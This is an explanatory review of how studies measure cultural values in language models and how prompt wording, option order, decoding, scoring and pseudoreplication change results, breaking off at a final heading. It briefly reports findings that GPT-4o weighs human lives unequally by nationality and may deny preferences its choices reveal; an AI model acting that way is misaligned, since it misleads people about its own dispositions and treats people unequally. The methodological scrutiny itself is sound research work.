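# How Robust Are Reported Cultural and Demographic Differences in the Values of Language Models?

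## How do researchers compare the values of language models, and why might the results mislead?

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of human writing to produce text. People ask these programs about religion, politics, family and health, and the answers can lean one way or another. Researchers measure this lean with a method from social science. They give a model a questionnaire written for people and compare its answers with those of people in many countries. They call the closeness of the match cultural alignment. Such studies have concluded that a model holds Western values, that Chinese and American models differ, or that a model can or cannot represent some group of people. Any such conclusion may describe the model, or it may be an artifact, meaning a result of the study's method rather than of the property the study claims to measure.

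### The questionnaires

Much of the human data comes from the World Values Survey, which the political scientist Ronald Inglehart started in 1981. It has since run in more than 120 societies, with a new representative survey about every five years. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) lists 25 publications that gave surveys to language models, nine of which used the World Values Survey.

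Inglehart and Christian Welzel used ten questions from the World Values Survey to place countries on a map with two axes. According to the survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), the axis from traditional to secular-rational values reflects how large a role religious doctrine plays in a society, and the axis from survival to self-expression values reflects how far people plan their lives independently of obligations to kin. The map simplifies a great deal. When Tao, Viberg and colleagues, in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), rebuilt it from 393,536 sets of answers, the two axes captured 39% of the variation in those answers.

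Geert Hofstede, a Dutch scholar of organizations, based his scheme for comparing countries on questionnaires that IBM employees filled in around 1970. *Measuring Cultural Dimensions* (Gerlach and Eriksson, 2021) describes the six dimensions the scheme now has: individualism (people look after themselves and their immediate families), power distance (people with little power accept that others have more), masculinity (a preference for achievement and assertiveness), uncertainty avoidance (discomfort with ambiguity), long-term orientation (thrift and education as preparation for the future) and indulgence (freedom to enjoy life). The 24-question Values Survey Module scores countries on each dimension.

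Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built GlobalOpinionQA, a newer dataset, to test language models. As described in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, it contains 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. Each question includes the share of respondents in each country who picked each option.

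### One question, from interview to score

Take a single item (one survey question) from the World Values Survey. Interviewers ask whether, generally speaking, most people can be trusted, or whether one needs to be very careful in dealing with people. Countries differ enormously here. Our World in Data's *When asked if most people can be trusted, responses vary significantly* puts the trusting share at over 60% in the Nordic countries, around 26% in France and Italy, and as low as 5% in places like Colombia and Peru. The World Values Survey (2024) file for the United States has 1,028 trusting answers among 2,596 people interviewed in 2017, or 39.6%. In the World Values Survey (2023) file for China, from 2018, it is 1,969 of 3,036, or 64.9%. (These are raw counts, without the weights that statisticians use to make a sample resemble its country.)

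To put this item to a model, researchers write a prompt, the text that the model receives. Tao and colleagues opened theirs with "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question." The question followed, with trust as option A and caution as option B, and then an instruction to reply with a letter and give no reasons. Interviewers don't tell people to answer as an average human being, so this opening is an addition to the original survey. Because the wording might matter, Tao and colleagues also tried nine variants of the opening, such as "typical person" and "world citizen". Libovický used the same survey but dropped questions about income, health and personal experience, which models tend to refuse, and changed "your life" to "human life". He also asked for each answer in two ways, once as a number alone and once with the reasoning written out first.

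Researchers then record the model's answer. The model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and software picks one. Researchers can read the probabilities of A and B directly, as Durmus and colleagues did. They can also have the software always pick the most likely option, as Tao and colleagues did, or have it draw at random in proportion to the probabilities many times and count the results.

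Then the answer needs a score. Durmus and colleagues treat the model's probabilities as one distribution, *P*, and a country's shares as another, *Q*. They compute the Jensen–Shannon distance between them and subtract it from 1:

$$S = 1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log_2 \frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log_2 \frac{Q_i}{M_i}}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

With base-2 logarithms, which are used here, *S* is 1 when the two distributions are identical and 0 when they have no option in common. A country's score is the average of *S* over all questions. The table below shows *S* on the trust item for three invented sets of model answers, leaving out the few people who gave no answer.

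| Model's probability of "most people can be trusted" | Similarity to the US sample | Similarity to the Chinese sample |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 90% | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| 100% | 0.37 | 0.55 |

A model that gives the trusting answer a 51% probability is slightly closer to the Americans than to the Chinese. If the researcher keeps only the most likely answer letter, the same model is recorded as 100% trusting, and China becomes the nearer country, although the model has not changed. This example uses one question with two options. Over hundreds of questions, some of these distortions will presumably cancel, but not necessarily all of them.

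Tao and colleagues, who used the cultural map, scored the trust item in yet another way. They turned each letter into a number and standardized it against the human answers. They then combined the ten numbers using weights from a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums along which people's answers vary most. This gives the model two coordinates on the map, and the score is its straight-line distance from each country.

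Scoring models against averages can make a model look representative even when few people share its answer. For another of the map's ten items, respondents rate how important God is in their lives from 1 to 10. In the American data from the World Values Survey, 39.3% chose 10, 15.7% chose 1, and the mean was about 6.7. A model that always answered 7 would look very American by this measure, though only 5.9% of the Americans gave that answer.

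Researchers have not settled on one way to get answers from models or to compare those answers with human data. Of the 25 publications in Libovický's list, five read probabilities directly, three took the most likely answer, and seven randomly sampled one answer per question. The publications that compared models with human data used eight measures in total.

### Four claims that need separate evidence

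Writers often use the phrase "the values of a language model" for four different things. The first is the model's default position, meaning the answers it gives when the prompt names no country or group. The second is a difference between models whose developers work in different countries, usually China and the United States. The third is a difference between the answers one model gives in different languages, such as Chinese and English. The fourth is how closely a model can imitate the people of some country or group. Researchers test this by telling the model to answer as a member of the group (persona prompting) and comparing its answers with what those people said.

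Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others, and Durmus and colleagues found a clear example in a single model. By default, its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When the prompt asked how someone from Russia or China would respond, the answers moved toward that country's. But when the researchers translated the questions into Russian and named no country, the answers stayed closer to American opinion than to Russian. Someone who saw only the Russian-language result might wrongly conclude that the model could not imitate Russian opinion, while the result from prompts that named a country might wrongly lead someone to expect that a Russian user would get answers close to Russian opinion.

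A prompt's language and persona can both affect a model's answers. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, a 2026 study of attitudes to mental health, varied the two separately. Models rated a case of depression as more severe and recommended a therapist more readily when given the same information in English rather than Chinese. The persona's effect seemed to depend on the model.

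Differences between models are hard to attribute to the developer's country because companies also differ in many other ways. *Faithful or evasive?*, a study of how Chinese and American models translate official Chinese texts, cites an earlier comparison in which models grouped more by how their developers had shaped their behavior than by where those developers were.

A model's default position is also easy to overread, because the group it is "most similar to" may still differ from it greatly. Durmus and colleagues asked their model to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, and it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%. The economy was the choice of 41.2% of Americans, 48.67% of Turks and 83.08% of Russians. Of the three groups, Americans are the closest to the model, but they are still far from it.

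### Lessons from the replication crisis

Psychologists have already found that many published findings in their field depended on how researchers ran the studies. The best-known test, *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals, using the original materials where available and samples large enough to detect the reported effects. Of the original studies, 97% had statistically significant results (results that would be unlikely if there were no effect), but only 36% of the replications did. The effects in the replications were on average half as large as in the originals.

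Later work suggests that psychology is not unusual. *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested* (Dolan, 2026) describes a large project that found similar success rates in economics, education, business, sociology and political science. The 36% figure does not, however, measure the share of psychology that is true. *Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) examined 274 replicated effects from six fields and found that one original study plus one replication often contain too little information for a verdict either way.

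Fraud explains little of this. The usual diagnosis is researcher degrees of freedom: defensible choices that a researcher can make in more than one way and that can change the result. Which participants to exclude is one such choice, and so are when to stop collecting data and which outcome to treat as the main one. The arithmetic is unforgiving. If there is no effect, and a researcher tries 20 independent analyses at the customary 5% threshold, the chance that at least one comes out significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. (Analyses of the same data overlap, so the true figure is usually lower than this, but still well above 5%.)

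Researchers can get a misleading result without deliberately searching for one. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken described a "garden of forking paths", in which a researcher makes choices that each seem reasonable at the time and runs only one analysis, but would have run a different one had the data looked different.

A recent project held the data fixed to isolate the effect of analysis. More than 450 researchers reanalyzed the original data of 100 papers, each testing one claim. *Same Data, Divergent Results* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) reports that 74% of the reanalyses reached the same conclusion as the original authors, and 2% found an effect in the opposite direction. Effect sizes were much less stable, with only 34% of the reanalyses coming within 0.05 standard deviations of the published figure. This matters for research on language models, where claims are often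 about size, such as how far a model is from a country or which country is nearest.

Psychologists developed two main remedies. The first is preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses, methods and decision rules before collecting any data, so that nobody can adjust them afterwards to suit the result. The second is multiverse analysis. A specification is one complete set of choices for running and analyzing a study, and in a multiverse analysis researchers run every defensible specification and report all the results.

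Both remedies deal with flexibility, but a study without it can still measure the wrong thing. A measurement is reliable if it repeats and valid if it measures what researchers say it measures. Hofstede's questionnaire has problems with both even when people answer it. Gerlach and Eriksson tested three of its scales on 22,863 people in 57 countries. They used Cronbach's alpha, which is high when the items on a scale rise and fall together and for which 0.70 is the usual minimum. Individualism scored 0.04, indulgence 0.31 and power distance −0.71. The resulting country scores also correlated only weakly (0.17 to 0.28) with the official ones. Most participants were students, which might explain some of the mismatch. Hofstede warned in 2013 that scores from a new population are not comparable with his published country scores unless the samples match in everything but nationality. By that standard,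 it is hard to see how researchers could compare a language model's scores with his.

The map's items raise a validity problem specific to models. One asks whether the respondent has ever signed a petition and another asks how proud they are of their nationality, but a model has no nationality and has never signed a petition. When told to reply with a letter or a number, it will usually do so anyway, possibly giving the same answer every time, which would make the measurement perfectly reliable but not valid. Durmus and colleagues acknowledged that such surveys have limited construct validity when the respondent is a model. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) identified another assumption, that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on the rest.

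Researcher degrees of freedom may well do more damage here than they did in psychology. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, compares kinds of research by how many defensible choices a study involves and how much another run costs. Experiments on people involve many choices, but recruiting and paying participants is slow and expensive, which limits how many versions researchers can try. Conventional tests of machine learning systems are cheap to run, but their fixed questions and standard metrics leave less to choose. Behavioral experiments on language models also involve many choices, but another run takes seconds and costs cents, so researchers can try many versions.

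Each choice in a study's design also multiplies the number of possible versions. Ten wordings, five models, three languages, two answer formats and three scoring measures already make 900 specifications, and a published paper may report one of them. Readers can't tell whether a researcher tried dozens of prompts, or tested other companies' models and left them out. Even a result that holds across several models is less reassuring than it seems if someone picked those models after seeing the results. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of one experiment, which tested whether an irrelevant number in the prompt pulls a model's estimates toward it. The results ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative.

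Because language models are cheap to study, researchers can often run 900 versions of the same study, whereas a psychologist could never recruit fresh participants for each one.

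## Which choices in a study change the answer, and by how much?

Some of those 900 versions would give nearly the same result, and others would reverse it. Khan and colleagues measured how several choices affected the results for five large models from 2024 and early 2025 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large). For the survey part of their study, they took 180 items from GlobalOpinionQA with four-point answer scales and complete data for 15 countries. They used settings that remove almost all randomness from a model's answers and averaged three runs, so chance probably explains little of what they found.

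The yardstick was the between-country spread, the standard deviation of national average answers. It is 0.114 on a scale from 0 at one end of the answer options to 1 at the other. One step on a four-point scale is 0.333, so a model's average moves by more than 0.114 if its answers shift one step in the same direction on just over a third of the questions.

### Option order, labels and wording

Khan and colleagues listed the options for questions such as "How important is religion in your life?" either from "very important" to "not at all important" or in reverse. Separately, they asked the models to answer with either an option's number or its full text. Both changes significantly altered the answers of all five models, and the effects were often larger than 0.114.

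Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025), in *Break the Checkbox*, reversed the answer options on the ten questions behind the cultural map. They told five models to answer as a 52-year-old married man from Berlin, Dhaka or New York, and scored the answers against survey data from that man's country, with partial credit for close answers. With English prompts, reversing the options changed the score by an average of 8 percentage points in either direction. Scores rose in ten of the fifteen model-city pairs and fell in five, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so option order seems to add scatter without consistently raising or lowering scores.

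Reversing the order changed the conclusion for GPT-4. It imitated the American best with the original order (74%, against 69% for the German and 66% for the Bangladeshi), but worst with the reversed order (49%). Part of this change may be due to chance, because the test had only ten questions and the models' answers were generated with some randomness.

The effect of option order and labels also depends on how researchers extract the answer. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) had ten open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) simulate the political answers of Americans and Germans, producing 32 million responses. They wrote the options out in full or labeled them A, B, C, in the original or reversed order. They measured how well each model's answers agreed across these variants with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for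 agreement expected by chance. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), kappa was 0.27 when the researchers took the answer from the model's probabilities for the first piece of text, a common method. It was 0.74 when software let the model write only valid options. With the same restriction, kappa was 0.18 for models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, so an order effect in a very small model is weak evidence about a large one.

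Rewording the question can also change the answer. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' political answers across languages, first with the official wording and then with paraphrases. Several differences between French and English remained after paraphrasing. Differences between Spanish and English were less stable, and some individual shifts changed direction.

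### The number of scale points

Khan and colleagues also built a hiring task, in which a model reveals a preference by judging job applicants. GPT-4o rewrote technology-sector cover letters in two opposite tones for each of Hofstede's six dimensions, for example an individualist and a collectivist version of the same letter. The five models then judged 600 such pairs under several versions of the task. The table shows how far each change moved the ratings, with an asterisk marking statistically significant shifts (p < 0.05).

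| Dimension | Rating letters separately instead of comparing them | Using 4, 5 or 6 scale points | Changing the model's role | Asking for reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.043 | 0.069* | 0.293* | 0.178 |
| Indulgence | 0.168* | 0.088* | 0.064 | 0.487* |
| Long-term orientation | 0.053 | 0.067* | 0.367* | 0.770* |
| Masculinity | 0.076* | 0.031 | 0.088 | 0.283* |
| Power distance | 0.025 | 0.046* | 0.106 | 0.015 |
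| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.102* | 0.043* | 0.338* | 0.298 |

The number of scale points had small effects, which were significant on five of the six dimensions. Only the five-point scale had a neutral midpoint, so this test can't separate the effect of the number of points from the effect of offering a neutral answer.

The table's columns aren't fully comparable. Those for scale points and roles give the standard deviation of several averages, while the other two compare a pair of averages using the formula $|w_1\mu_1 - w_2\mu_2|$, where $\mu$ is the average rating in a condition and $w$ is that condition's share of all the ratings. If one condition has more ratings than the other, this formula gives a positive number even when the averages are identical, which might be why a shift of 0.298 is not significant in the table while one of 0.102 is. This doesn't affect the significance tests,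 which compare each result with what the same formula gives after random shuffling. In the 180-question survey test, where the two formats presumably had equal numbers of answers, the formula would halve the true difference, so the comparison with 0.114 may understate the effects.

### A neutral option, and the value of a life

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues reported that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. They didn't ask the model for a ranking. They described two outcomes, such as saving some number of people in one country or in another, asked which it would prefer, and told it to respond with only "A" or "B". They put each question 20 times, ten in each order. From the choices they estimated a utility for each outcome, meaning a number for how strongly the model prefers it, and then fitted a curve for each country *X*, where *N*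 is the number of lives:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

Two groups of lives count as equally valuable when the model's utilities for them are equal. If two countries have the same slope *a*, one life in the first is worth $e^{(b_1-b_2)/a}$ lives in the second. For GPT-4o, this calculation gives roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

This exchange rate is very sensitive to the slope. If *b* differs by 0.23 between two countries, the exchange rate is about 1.6 to 1 with a slope of 0.5, but 10 to 1 with a slope of 0.1. A large exchange rate could therefore come from a model that favors one country only slightly but whose choices depend little on how many lives are at stake.

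Khan and colleagues suspected that the result depended on the lack of a neutral option. They asked GPT-4o whether it would prefer to save a person from one country or a person from another, for every pair of the 11 countries in the original analysis, in both orders and three times. GPT-4o favored some countries over others, much as before, when it answered on a four-point scale from a strong preference for one person to a strong preference for the other. When the scale also had a midpoint labeled "No preference", GPT-4o chose it in 100% of comparisons, so every country scored 0.50.

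The retest differed from the original experiment in three ways. Both versions used graded scales instead of a choice between two letters, GPT-4o only compared one life with one life, and Khan and colleagues did not calculate exchange rates. Comparisons of single lives are still relevant because ln 1 is 0, so the utility of one life is just *b*. If GPT-4o is really neutral between single lives, *b* is the same for every country. But the retest can't show how GPT-4o would choose between one Japanese life and five American lives if it could answer "No preference", and exchange rates are about choices between different numbers of lives.

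The neutral answers may also be misleading. Training may have taught the model to answer "No preference" whenever someone asks it to rank people by nationality, while it still favors some nationalities in decisions where that answer isn't available. Similarly, a manager who sincerely reports having no preference between two groups of applicants may still hire mostly from one. Mazeika and colleagues also note that GPT-4o may deny having a preference when asked directly, even though its choices taken together reveal one.

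They also address the worry that forced choice invents preferences. When GPT-4o is close to indifferent, it tends to pick "A" whatever "A" stands for, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to pick "B". Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o picked "A" in both orders, but when the sum was $1,000 or $10,000, it picked the same item in both orders. Averaging over the two orders turns "always A" into an even split, so a model that was indifferent in this way would end up with equal utilities. Utilities fitted to random answers correctly predict 50.3% of new choices, while those fitted to GPT-4o's answers predict 92.0%.

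GPT-4o's forced choices have a pattern, and the four-point version of the retest, which also used both orders, supports this. But a consistent choice may still reflect a weak preference. Someone who thinks two charities are equally good might give to the same one every year. Mazeika and colleagues also found that utilities correlated strongly across seven languages, several sets of option labels and different phrasings of the question. But the outcomes they compared included some as different as saving a child from a terminal illness and saving an AI company's model from deletion. Outcomes this different will probably keep their order under most wordings, so a high correlation across them doesn't guarantee that much smaller gaps between countries are stable.

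Mazeika and colleagues do not appear to have replied to the retest. The version of their paper published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 repeats the exchange rates and does not cite the retest.

Evidence from later models supports parts of both positions. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) covers seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. Rankings fitted to the models' forced choices about countries predicted 93% of new choices on average, but the paper also reports a gap between such rankings and the models' behavior. *Mind the Gap* (2026) offered 24 models the extra answers "Equal Preference" and "Depends". When asked directly for their preferences, the models gave one of these answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. "Depends" does not mean indifference, and we learn very little about any particular question from a model that answers all of them neutrally.

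The evidence supports a narrower claim than the original one. GPT-4o consistently favors some countries when it must choose between lives in different countries, but it declines to choose between single lives when allowed to. Neither result establishes how it would act in a real decision.

### Reasons first, and the role in the prompt

Asking for two or three sentences of reasoning before the rating produced the largest shifts in the hiring task, 0.770 for long-term orientation and 0.487 for indulgence. It made almost no difference to power distance.

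Reasoning before answering does not reliably bring a model's answers closer to those of humans. Libovický gave 143 World Values Survey questions to four small models and compared their answers with those of Americans. Across the eight combinations of four models and two ways of picking an answer, reasoning brought the model's answers closer to the Americans' in five and moved them further away in three.

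In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters partly on survey answers from two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mixed in known proportions. The models' answers roughly matched the mix when they reasoned first, but overrepresented the larger group when they answered directly. The same model can therefore look more one-sided in a study that asks for only a letter than in one that lets it reason.

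Khan and colleagues varied the role by telling the models that they were a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. This had significant effects of 0.293 to 0.367 on three dimensions. It is debatable whether the change was trivial, as they considered it, because only the hiring manager was said to work for "an organization focused on improvement and progress". A model could reasonably respond to that phrase by favoring applicants who plan ahead and tolerate uncertainty, and the two dimensions that moved most were long-term orientation and uncertainty avoidance.

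### Picking the most likely answer or sampling

Researchers call it greedy decoding when software always picks the most likely next piece of text. Libovický compared it with random sampling, using the mean squared difference between the model's answers $m_i$ and the human averages $h_i$, with every question rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$\text{MSD} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i-h_i)^2$$

By this measure, the distance between human populations ranges from 0.009 (the United States and Britain) to 0.069 (Germany and Iran). The distances between the models and Americans were as follows.

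| Model | Number only, greedy | Number only, sampled | Reasons first, greedy | Reasons first, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

When Mistral gives its reasons before its answer, sampling makes it look about as close to Americans as some Western countries are to each other, while greedy decoding makes it look much further from Americans than Germans are from Iranians. Sampling gave a smaller distance than greedy decoding in all eight comparisons, though the difference was tiny for EuroLLM when it gave reasons first.

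The models' rank order also changes. Qwen, the only one of the four from a Chinese developer, is the closest to Americans in the first column and the furthest from them in the third. Someone could use this table to argue that Chinese models share American values, or that they don't, by reporting only one column.

Part of the advantage of sampling is probably arithmetic. As in the earlier trust example, if a model would answer yes 60% of the time, greedy decoding records it as always answering yes. That gives a squared difference of 0.16 from a country where 60% of people answer yes. With many samples, the difference would be close to zero.

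Sampling helps only if there are enough samples. Libovický needed about 100 per question before the mean squared difference settled to within 0.005 of its final value. Even 0.005 is more than half the distance between the United States and Britain. Most earlier studies that sampled used ten or fewer samples.

The effect of decoding may also depend on whether researchers are trying to match individual people or a whole country. Ahnert and colleagues found no clear pattern in the effect of decoding when they used models to predict individuals' answers. A single best guess is suited to predicting one person's vote, but not to reproducing the spread of answers in a country.

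### Refusals and scoring

When a model can answer in its own words, it sometimes doesn't take a position. Kabir and colleagues turned the survey questions into propositions and asked for the model's opinion, then used GPT-4o to convert the replies into survey answers. Between 4.75% and 7% of the replies for Germany and the United States didn't match any survey option. All the replies for Bangladesh matched one, as did all the replies to the original multiple-choice questions.

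These refusals were concentrated in questions about God and abortion. Kabir and colleagues suggest that the refusals reflect the values of secular societies, where people treat such matters as private. The models may instead avoid these topics for reasons unrelated to Germans or Americans. Either way, dropping the refusals would remove some of the questions that most separate countries on the cultural map.

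Researchers have no common rule for handling refusals, invalid answers and neutral answers. Kabir and colleagues coded refusals as 0, and Ahnert and colleagues counted invalid answers as wrong when measuring accuracy. *Mind the Gap* excluded neutral answers from its rankings, and Libovický rewrote or removed questions that models were likely to refuse.

Asking for free text instead of multiple-choice answers changed the scores much more than refusals alone could. Answering as an American, Llama 3.3 scored 47% on multiple-choice questions and 78% when told to take a clear stance in its own words. With the same change, GPT-4o's score when answering as a German fell from 75% to 60%.

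The last choice is how to turn the answers into a score. Kabir and colleagues used a strict score, which counts only exact matches, and one that gives partial credit. On the American multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 tied at 50% on the strict score, but GPT-4 led 74% to 66% with partial credit.

Libovický also measured distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the whole spread of answers and heavily penalizes cases where one side almost never gives an answer that is common on the other. When LLaMA 3 answered with only a number, sampling moved it closer to Americans by mean squared difference (from 0.098 to 0.073) but further away by divergence (from 1.71 to 2.99). Across all setups, the two measures correlated at 0.83 for Mistral but only 0.28 for LLaMA 3.

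### Do newer models show the same effects?

Larger models answer more consistently in some respects. In the study by Ahnert and colleagues, agreement across option orders and labels rose from 0.18 in the smallest models to 0.74 in the largest when software restricted the answers models could give, but it did not rise when the researchers used the probabilities of the first token. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models less often pick the same letter regardless of which option it labels. So order effects may well be smaller in current models, but none of the order or decoding measurements described here comes from a model released in 2026.

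Libovický's results are the least reliable guide to current systems, because all four models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and dated from 2023 or 2024. The arithmetic behind the effect of greedy decoding applies to any model that varies its answers, but the effect could be much larger or smaller in current models. *Mind the Gap* and *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* provide newer evidence that neutral options and wording still matter.

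The effects in this table are in different units, so their sizes can't be compared from row to row.

| Choice | Measured effect | Models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option order; number or full text | Often above the between-country spread of 0.114 | Five large models, 2024–25 | Khan and colleagues |
| Option order | Score for imitating a country changed by 8 points on average and 24 at most | Five large models, 2024–25 | Kabir and colleagues |
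| Method of extracting the answer | Agreement across orders and labels of 0.27 or 0.74 | Open-weight, 32–70 billion parameters | Ahnert and colleagues |
| Number of scale points | 0.031 to 0.088 | Five large models, 2024–25 | Khan and colleagues |
| Neutral option | "No preference" in 100% of comparisons between lives | GPT-4o | Khan and colleagues |
| "Equal Preference" and "Depends" | Chosen 48.2% to 100% of the time | 24 models, some from 2025 | *Mind the Gap* |
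| Reasons first | 0.015 to 0.770 | Five large models, 2024–25 | Khan and colleagues |
| Role in the prompt | 0.064 to 0.367 | Five large models, 2024–25 | Khan and colleagues |
| Greedy or sampled | Distance from Americans of 0.188 or 0.022 | Mistral 7B, 2023 | Libovický |
| Allowing free text | 4.75% to 7% unusable replies for two countries, none for the third | Five large models, 2024–25 | Kabir and colleagues |
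| Distance measure | Sampling moved the model closer by one measure, further by another | LLaMA 3 8B, 2024 | Libovický |

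## When is a difference between two models larger than the noise?

Suppose two models answer ten survey items, and their averages differ by 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap is almost as large as the between-country spread of 0.114 that Khan and colleagues used as a yardstick, so a researcher might well report it as a cultural difference. Whether a second study would find the same gap depends on how much it would change with other wordings, other items and other random draws. Many researchers ask each question many times and count every answer as a separate observation, which can make the error look far smaller than it is.

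### Why 30 repeats are not 30 observations

When a researcher asks one model 30 times whether most people can be trusted, all 30 answers come from the same probabilities, whereas 30 people in a poll would each answer from their own experience. The repeats give a good estimate of the model's probabilities for that item in that wording, but they don't show how it would answer a reworded question or a different one.

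Ecologists use the term pseudoreplication for the mistake of counting repeated measurements of one thing as measurements of many things. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) apply the term to language models in *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values, and argue for treating the item as the unit of analysis. Miller (2024) gives the same advice for tests of ability in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Researchers should first average the repeats of each item, then calculate the error from the spread of those averages.

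Repeating the same prompt also can't show whether a result depends on its wording. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, describes models that seemed to have human-like preferences in moral dilemmas. When other researchers changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", many of the preferences reversed. Collecting a thousand more answers with the original labels would have made the first result look more certain.

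*Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) illustrates this problem with a thought experiment that the psycholinguist Herbert Clark used in 1973. One experimenter believes that people handle nouns better than verbs, another believes the opposite, and both are wrong. Each draws up a short list of words and tests many people. If the first list happens to have easy nouns and the second easy verbs, both experimenters will get significant results. Testing more people will only strengthen those results, because the difference between the words on each list is real. In a study of a language model, the prompt wording corresponds to the word list, and the repeated runs correspond to the people.

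### The error of a difference

Suppose a researcher gives two models the same *k* items in the same *v* wordings, with *r* repeats of each combination. The variance of the difference between their averages is

$$\text{Var}(\text{difference}) = 2\left(\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model-by-prompt}}}{v} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model-by-item}}}{k} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}{vkr}\right)$$

and its square root is the standard error. Model-by-prompt variance is large if a new wording moves some models more than others. Model-by-item variance is large if models differ more on some items than on others. The residual is the variation between repeats plus anything the other terms leave out. The formula follows from a rule in Brennan (1992), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*: divide each source of variance by the number of conditions the average covers. The 2 is there because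 both models contribute error.

A wording that raises both models' scores equally cancels out of the difference between them, and so does an item that every model rates highly. Using the same questions for both models can therefore reduce the noise a lot. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a coding test with 164 questions. A gap has to reach about 11 percentage points to be significant if researchers compare only the two models' overall scores, but 2 to 4 points are enough if they compare the models question by question and average over repeated answers.

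This cancellation doesn't happen when researchers compare a model with a country. World Values Survey respondents never saw the prompt, so any effect it has on the model's score remains in the measured distance between the two.

Now take some invented numbers: standard deviations of 0.10 for model-by-prompt, 0.20 for model-by-item and 0.15 for the residual, with ten items. One wording with 30 repeats gives a standard error of

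$$\sqrt{2\left(\frac{0.01}{1} + \frac{0.04}{10} + \frac{0.0225}{300}\right)} \approx 0.17$$

Using twenty wordings with one repeat gives about 0.10 and requires 200 answers per model instead of 300. The 30 repeats nearly eliminate the residual, but it was already the smallest of the three terms.

A researcher who treats the 300 answers as independent will underestimate the standard error. Within a single wording, the standard deviation of the answers is $\sqrt{0.20^2 + 0.15^2} = 0.25$, so this researcher calculates a standard error of $0.25\sqrt{2/300}$, or 0.02. The gap of 0.10 then appears to be five standard errors, when it is actually 0.6 standard errors. Even if the two models had identical averages across all possible wordings and items, this researcher would report a significant difference about 81% of the time.

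Grouping the answers by item corrects part of this. Survey statisticians use the design effect, which Didenko and colleagues give as $1 + \rho(n-1)$, where *n* is the number of answers in each group and $\rho$ is how strongly answers in the same group resemble each other. Here $\rho$ is 0.04/0.0625, or 0.64, so the design effect is 19.6 and the 300 answers are equivalent to about 15 independent ones. The standard error rises to 0.09, which is still only about half the true value, because a study with one wording can't measure how much the wording matters.

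The table shows four ways to collect 300 answers from each model, using the same invented numbers.

| Wordings | Items | Repeats | Standard error | Standard error if the claim is only about these items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 0.168 | 0.142 |
| 1 | 300 | 1 | 0.143 | 0.142 |
| 30 | 10 | 1 | 0.094 | 0.029 |
| 10 | 30 | 1 | 0.069 | 0.046 |

The last column leaves out the model-by-item term, which is legitimate if the claim is only that one model scores higher than another on these particular questions. Wang compares this to a driving test whose questions are public, where the only aim is to pass. But most researchers who study cultural alignment want to draw conclusions about a model's values, and then the ten questions are a sample of the many they could have asked. With ten items, the standard error in this example cannot fall below 0.089, however many wordings or repeats they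 use.

The formula slightly overstates how much repeating a question reduces the noise. Some of the residual may come from particular wordings of particular items, and repeating the question doesn't reduce that part. If all of the residual came from this source, the first row of the table would be 0.180 instead of 0.168.

Greedy decoding (setting the temperature to zero) doesn't solve the problem either. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test on which the model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At normal temperature, the variance between questions is 1/12. At zero, every probability becomes 0 or 1, and the variance between questions triples to 1/4. Repeated answers to the same question now agree perfectly, but the noise has moved into the variance between questions, which only more questions can reduce.

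### How large is each source of noise in practice?

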